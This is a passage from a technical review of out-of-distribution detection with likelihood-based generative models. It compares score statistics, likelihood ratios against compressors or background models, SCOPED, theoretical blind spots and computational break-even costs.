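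Stopping training early does not reliably improve detection, though. For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the version after 100 epochs did better than the finished model on three OOD collections but worse on ImageNet32, with an AUROC of 0.589 against 0.700. For the Glow trained on ImageNet32, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.895 after 40 epochs and 0.999 after full training. The best reported stopping point varies from 1 epoch to 150, depending on the training collection and the number of images per test. A developer without OOD examples has no obvious way to choose it. If Montazeran and Köthe picked each stopping point by its AUROC, the comparison is also biased towards early stopping, because it uses the best of several checkpoints but only one finished model.

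Their results for finished models also differ sharply from those of Dauncey and colleagues. For a Glow trained on ImageNet32 and tested on single CelebA faces, Montazeran and Köthe report an AUROC of 0.9998, while Dauncey and colleagues report 0.300 for the same kind of model and OOD score. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures are 0.9996 and 0.438. ImageNet32 and CIFAR-10 have similar content, so near-perfect separation suggests that the detector may be responding to a difference in image resizing or storage. That would fit with Bergamin and colleagues' finding that, for faces under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, changing the resizing method raised the AUROC of even plain likelihood from 0.53 to 0.94. A developer should therefore check that ordinary and OOD test images were processed the same way before trusting a high AUROC.

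### Newer models and text

Work from 2026 extends some competing methods to newer models, but the score statistic appears to remain untested on most of them. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) trains a flow-matching model on recordings of electrical activity in the brain and evaluates likelihood, single-input typicality and DoSE. Its version of DoSE uses the log-likelihood and its two component terms, but no gradient with respect to the weights.

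Dauncey and colleagues and Montazeran and Köthe both say their method has yet to be tested on large language models, and there seem to be no published results from such a test. Current text detectors use other methods. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines a language model's internal representations of individual tokens (words or pieces of words). With the detection threshold set for a 95% true positive rate, it cut the false positive rate from 27.84% to 4.67% on a news summarisation task, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on English-to-French translation.

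Some text systems use gradient lengths, but they take the gradient of a different loss. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) uses the gradient of a search model's training loss to find documents unlike those the model learned from. The paper also describes GradNorm, an earlier method for image classifiers that treats short gradients as the sign of an OOD input, the opposite of the rule for generative models. GradNorm's gradient comes from comparing the classifier's prediction with a uniform guess over all categories. A confident prediction is far from uniform, so it tends to produce a long gradient. Results for classifiers therefore don't show how well the score statistic would work on a language model.

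Applying the score statistic to a language model would also require a correction for length. The log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the score is a sum of one gradient per token. These gradients are uncorrelated under the model, so the Fisher information grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If a developer used one Fisher matrix averaged over texts of all lengths, long texts would get high score statistics just because they are long. Calibrating on held-out texts of similar length would correct the false alarm rate.

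## When avoiding the refit is an advantage

A developer who just wants to avoid refitting has other options besides the score statistic, and some of them take less computation per input.

### Ratios against a fixed alternative

The likelihood ratio statistic needs a refit because the new input determines the alternative distribution. If the developer chooses an alternative $p_{\text{alt}}$ before testing starts, the OOD score becomes

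$$R(x) = \log p_{\text{alt}}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

which takes two likelihoods and no gradient. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 gives this ratio a strong justification. If ordinary inputs come from $p_{\theta_0}$ and OOD inputs come from $p_{\text{alt}}$, no other test with the same false alarm rate detects more of the OOD inputs. The hard part is choosing $p_{\text{alt}}$.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that were not in the training set. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626, largely because it depended on GC-content, the percentage of a sequence's bases that are G or C. They treat such general properties as an input's background, separate from the patterns specific to the training classes. To model the background alone, they made damaged copies of the training data, swapping each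 base for a random different one with a fixed probability, usually 10 to 20%, and trained a second network on them as the alternative. If both networks model the background equally well, the background's contribution cancels in the ratio.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) used a general image model as the alternative. They had found that Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images (a varied collection of pictures) rank images by likelihood almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. Subtracting the Tiny Images model's log-likelihood removes most of what the models have in common.

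Joan Serrà and colleagues use a lossless image compressor such as PNG instead of training a second network (*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, 2019). A compressor that stores an image in $L(x)$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of about $2^{-L(x)}$, so the log-likelihood ratio in bits is $-\log_2 p_{\theta_0}(x) - L(x)$. House numbers have high likelihood under a model of photographs, which lowers their OOD score, but they also compress to small files, which raises it again.

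Schirrmeister and colleagues compared several alternatives for the same Glow models. The table gives AUROCs.

| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Ratio to PNG | Ratio to Glow on Tiny Images | Ratio to PixelCNN++ on Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
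| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a matching Glow as the alternative, the ratio does very well. Its 0.939 on house numbers is well above the 0.766 and 0.794 that Bergamin and colleagues got from the diagonal score statistic with their own Glow models, and its 0.668 on CIFAR-100 is above anything in their comparison. (The CIFAR-100 result may be flattering, because the creators of both CIFAR collections took the photographs from Tiny Images.)

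But the second model has to resemble the first. PixelCNN++ gives photographs much higher likelihoods than Glow does, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller, so the mixed ratio makes ordinary photographs look OOD. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) suggest that a ratio of two generative models works when both assign too high a likelihood to the same OOD images, so that the errors cancel. Glow and PixelCNN++ evidently don't share enough of their errors for this to happen.

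*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models, using a ratio that corrects for image complexity. It reports that complexity strongly affects the low-noise terms of the likelihood bound.

### What a fixed alternative assumes

Bergamin and colleagues object that all three methods require knowing about the OOD data, either to choose how to damage the training images or to choose a compressor. The objection is strongest against the damaged-copy method. Ren and colleagues tuned the damage rate on OOD examples, though not the ones in the final test. They used NotMNIST, a collection of letters, for the clothing model and grey versions of CIFAR-10 for the photograph model. They also show that simulated OOD data can be used for tuning. But Choi and colleagues found no way of damaging images that worked on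 every dataset they tried.

The method also seems sensitive to the type of model. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it reached 0.931 with PixelCNN++, but only 0.064 with Glow in earlier results that *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) reproduces. Kim and colleagues list a score of 0.193 for a VAE, which is also poor, but that figure probably doesn't measure the ratio at all, because their values for SVHN, CelebA, constant images and noise all equal the plain likelihood results that Xiao and colleagues had published.

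The compressor and the general image model need no OOD examples, so Bergamin and colleagues' objection is too strong if it means that the developer must have seen OOD data. But choosing either one still means guessing how OOD inputs will differ. PNG raises the OOD score of simple images, which helps when the training images are photographs and the OOD images are house numbers. When the roles are reversed, in the last row of the table, PNG lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744. The effect is more extreme in Barkley and colleagues' comparison, where a compressor ratio built on a diffusion model has AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.080 on the same two pairs.

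Example B, the normal distribution with mean 0 and a trained variance of 1, shows the same trade-off in one dimension. If the developer fixes the alternative at a variance of 4 and allows 5% false alarms, the ratio test flags every $x$ above 1.96 or below −1.96. It catches 33% of inputs drawn at variance 4, but only about 0.01% of those drawn at variance ¼, far below its false alarm rate. If the developer instead fixes the alternative at ¼, with the same false alarm rate, the test flags only values within 0.063 of zero. It then catches 10% of inputs drawn at variance ¼ and 2.5% of those drawn at variance 4.

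The score test is no more neutral than the ratio test in this example. The score statistic never exceeds 0.5 when $x^2$ is below 1, so at a 5% false alarm rate the score test flags exactly the same inputs as the ratio test against a variance of 4. The developer doesn't have to write down an assumption about the out-distribution, but the model's parameters and the Fisher matrix still determine which departures the score test can detect. That is more accurate than Bergamin and colleagues' description of their methods as working "without any assumptions on the out-distribution".

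### No test is best against every alternative

Zhang and colleagues prove that every test on single inputs has blind spots, even if the developer knows the training distribution $P$ perfectly. Their proof covers any statistic $\phi$ that turns one input into one number.

1. Group together all inputs that have the same value of $\phi$.
2. Within some of these groups, move probability from some inputs to others. This gives a new distribution $Q$ that differs from $P$.
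3. No probability has moved between groups, so $\phi$ has the same distribution under $Q$ as under $P$.

The test then flags inputs from $Q$ exactly as often as ordinary ones at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5. The proof requires that a non-negligible share of the groups contain more than one input that could actually occur. Images easily meet this condition because a 32-bit OOD score has about four billion possible values, while there are $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size.

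Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on zero. Whenever a point's two coordinates have opposite signs, they flip the sign of the second, which empties two of the four quadrants. The log-likelihood depends only on the distance from the centre, so flipping the signs doesn't change its distribution, and neither likelihood nor typicality can detect the change. If the two means are the free parameters, the score statistic also depends only on that distance. The all-positive inputs that the score statistic missed earlier are a many-dimensional version of this example.

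Zhang and colleagues conclude that no statistic is uniformly better than another unless one restricts the possible OOD distributions. To see why, suppose two tests have the same false alarm rate but flag different sets of ordinary inputs. Then each flags some inputs that the other passes. If all OOD inputs are among those that only the first test flags, the first test detects every one and the second detects none. The reverse happens if they are all among those that only the second test flags.

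Choosing a test for convenience doesn't mean giving up a universally best one, because none exists. But convenience isn't evidence that the test will catch the inputs that matter in a particular application. A hospital can often name some likely problems, such as a scan of the wrong body part, a new type of scanner or a patient who moved. It would learn more about the detector's usefulness by simulating a few hundred of each and running the detector on them than from a benchmark that tests whether it can tell photographs from house numbers.

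Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* to show that a single statistic can also fail to distinguish two OOD distributions. They keep several statistics from different noise levels of a diffusion model to classify the kind of OOD input as well as detect it. Using more statistics removes some blind spots but not all, since different images can have the same value for every statistic. Fisher's method combines the score statistic and typicality into one number, so the original theorem applies to it directly.

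### SCOPED

The method that Barkley and colleagues propose needs no refit because it doesn't compare two settings of the weights at all. It uses the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input, which a diffusion model learns during training. Write $s(x) = -\nabla_x \log p(x)$ for this gradient with its sign reversed. The statistic is its squared length divided by the total curvature of the log-density around the input:

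$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert s(x)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big)}.$$

The numerator and denominator of $T$ have the same average over samples from $p$, so ordinary inputs should have $T$ near 1. For a normal distribution with $d$ dimensions, mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ in each, $T(x) = \lVert x\rVert^2/(d\sigma^2)$. Here $T$ ranks inputs exactly as the score statistic does when the means are the free parameters, even though $T$ uses derivatives with respect to the input and the score statistic uses derivatives with respect to the parameters.

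Computing the full matrix of derivatives in the denominator would take too long, so SCOPED estimates its trace by multiplying the matrix by a random vector, which takes about as much computation as one more forward pass. It evaluates $T$ at two noise levels, one with almost no noise and one with about 95% of the signal left. At each level it fits a smooth curve to the values for in-distribution images, and the OOD score is high if either value is rare. Unusually small values raise the score as well as unusually large ones, so in the normal example SCOPED would flag the zero vector.

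Barkley and colleagues report that SCOPED averaged an AUROC of 0.892 over nine pairs of image collections, using about as much computation as four forward passes per image. The most accurate methods in their comparison averaged 0.928, and one of those needed ten passes. SCOPED scored 0.814 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.477, slightly worse than chance, on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

SCOPED needs only in-distribution data to choose its noise levels and calibrate. But Barkley and colleagues used one diffusion model trained on celebrity faces for every pair of datasets, even when CIFAR-10 or SVHN was the in-distribution dataset. They chose faces partly because earlier work had obtained strong OOD results that way, so some knowledge of the benchmarks influenced the method. Unlike the parameter gradient, the input gradient also changes with the pixel units.

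### The break-even point

Kim and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of how many inputs a developer must test before a one-step method repays its preparation. For a VAE with about 1.34 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, finding 30 directions of the Hessian took 3,371 seconds. After that, their Bayesian test took 0.11 seconds per image, against 0.30 for a 100-step refit of the encoder. For $N$ images the totals are equal when

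$$3{,}371 + 0.11N = 0.30N, \qquad N = \frac{3{,}371}{0.19} \approx 17{,}700.$$

At that point each method has run for about an hour and a half.

This calculation assumes the preparation ran on the same type of graphics card as the per-image tests and that both methods handle one image at a time. It counts only computing time, not accuracy or the work of writing the code. Calibration images count towards the break-even total, so a developer who calibrates on 5,000 images would break even after about 12,700 new ones.

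A diagonal Fisher matrix would lower the break-even point, since it needs only one gradient per training image. At the speeds Choi and colleagues measured for ROSE and likelihood regret, 50,000 gradients take under eight minutes, and the developer would break even after roughly 1,200 images.

The next table adds the fixed-alternative ratios. The row for the background model is approximate because its training time comes from a slightly smaller VAE that Kim and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST.

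| Method | Preparation | Time per image | 10,000 images | 100,000 images | 1 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit of the encoder | None | 0.30 s | 0.8 h | 8.3 h | 83 h |
| One-step Bayesian test | 3,371 s | 0.11 s | 1.2 h | 4.0 h | 31 h |
| Ratio to a background model | 13,448 s | 0.0125 s | 3.8 h | 4.1 h | 7.2 h |
| Ratio to a compressor | None | 0.0128 s | 0.04 h | 0.4 h | 3.6 h |

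The compressor ratio is the fastest from the first image, and the background model overtakes the one-step test after about 103,000 images. Speed is therefore a reason to choose a one-step test over a refit, but not over a fixed alternative. The break-even point matters less when someone is waiting for an answer, because the developer can do the preparation overnight, and each image then takes about a third as long as it would with a refit.

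### Where the score statistic fits

The case for the score statistic is strongest when the model is a large autoregressive model or flow, the system must judge a steady stream of inputs one by one, the weights are accessible, and there is no good guess about what OOD inputs will look like. Such a model has no encoder that can be refit safely, but the score statistic needs only one backward pass.

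Avoiding the refit matters more when inputs are judged one by one than when they are judged in batches. If a hospital receives 2,000 scans from a new scanner, it can refit the model to 1,000 of them and compare the old and new likelihoods on the other 1,000. This takes only one refit for the whole batch, and the hospital can detect overfitting on the held-out half. The score statistic also improves with larger batches, but it is no longer the only practical option.

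With a VAE, likelihood regret can refit safely and detects OOD inputs about as well as ROSE, so ROSE's one-step method mainly saves time. For a few hundred images, the time saved would not justify the extra programming.

Some developers can't compute gradients because another company hosts the model and returns only likelihoods. This rules out both the score statistic and an ordinary refit. These developers can still use a typicality test, or a likelihood ratio against a compressor or a second model.

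Simple models weaken the case too. Bergamin and colleagues tried probabilistic PCA, a Gaussian model in which images vary mainly along a small number of directions. When the model was trained on clothing, with digits as the OOD data, the score statistic had AUROCs of 0.951 with 50 directions and 0.963 with 100. Plain likelihood had 0.973 and 0.956, so the gradient added almost nothing. The score statistic did help with mixtures of 50 and 100 Gaussians, where its AUROCs were 0.878 and 0.874, against 0.663 and 0.687 for likelihood. On photographs against house numbers, both methods failed with probabilistic PCA and with the mixtures.

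The approximation is also unnecessary for probabilistic PCA. To refit the model to the training data plus the new image, the developer only has to update the mean and covariance matrix and perform one standard matrix decomposition, so they can compute the exact gain.

The score statistic can also fail badly for inputs far from what the model expects. Suppose the trained model is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails and density $1/(\pi(1+x^2))$, and only its centre is free. The score is $2x/(1+x^2)$ and the Fisher information is ½, so

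$$S_S = \frac{8x^2}{(1+x^2)^2}, \qquad S_{LR} = 2\ln(1+x^2).$$

At $x = 1$ the score statistic is 2, its highest possible value. At $x = 100$ it is 0.0008, lower than for almost any ordinary input, while the likelihood ratio statistic has risen to 18.4. The curve is nearly flat that far from its peak, so its slope doesn't show how much a long step would gain. If the width of the curve is free as well, the score statistic is exactly 2 for every $x$, so it detects nothing. The problem is milder for the logistic distributions that PixelCNN++ uses to describe pixels. The gradient for a distribution's centre levels off as the pixel moves away, but the gradient for its width keeps growing.

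Finally, even a single gradient can take too long. Dauncey and colleagues needed about a minute per image to compute the gradient of the full diffusion bound. At that speed, a 100-step refit would take more than an hour and a half per image, so the score statistic still saves about 99% of the computation. But estimating the Fisher matrix from 50,000 training images would take 35 days on the same hardware, and calibrating on 5,000 images would take another three and a half days. The developer would have to use part of the bound, as Dauncey and colleagues did, or a method such as SCOPED that never differentiates with respect to the weights.
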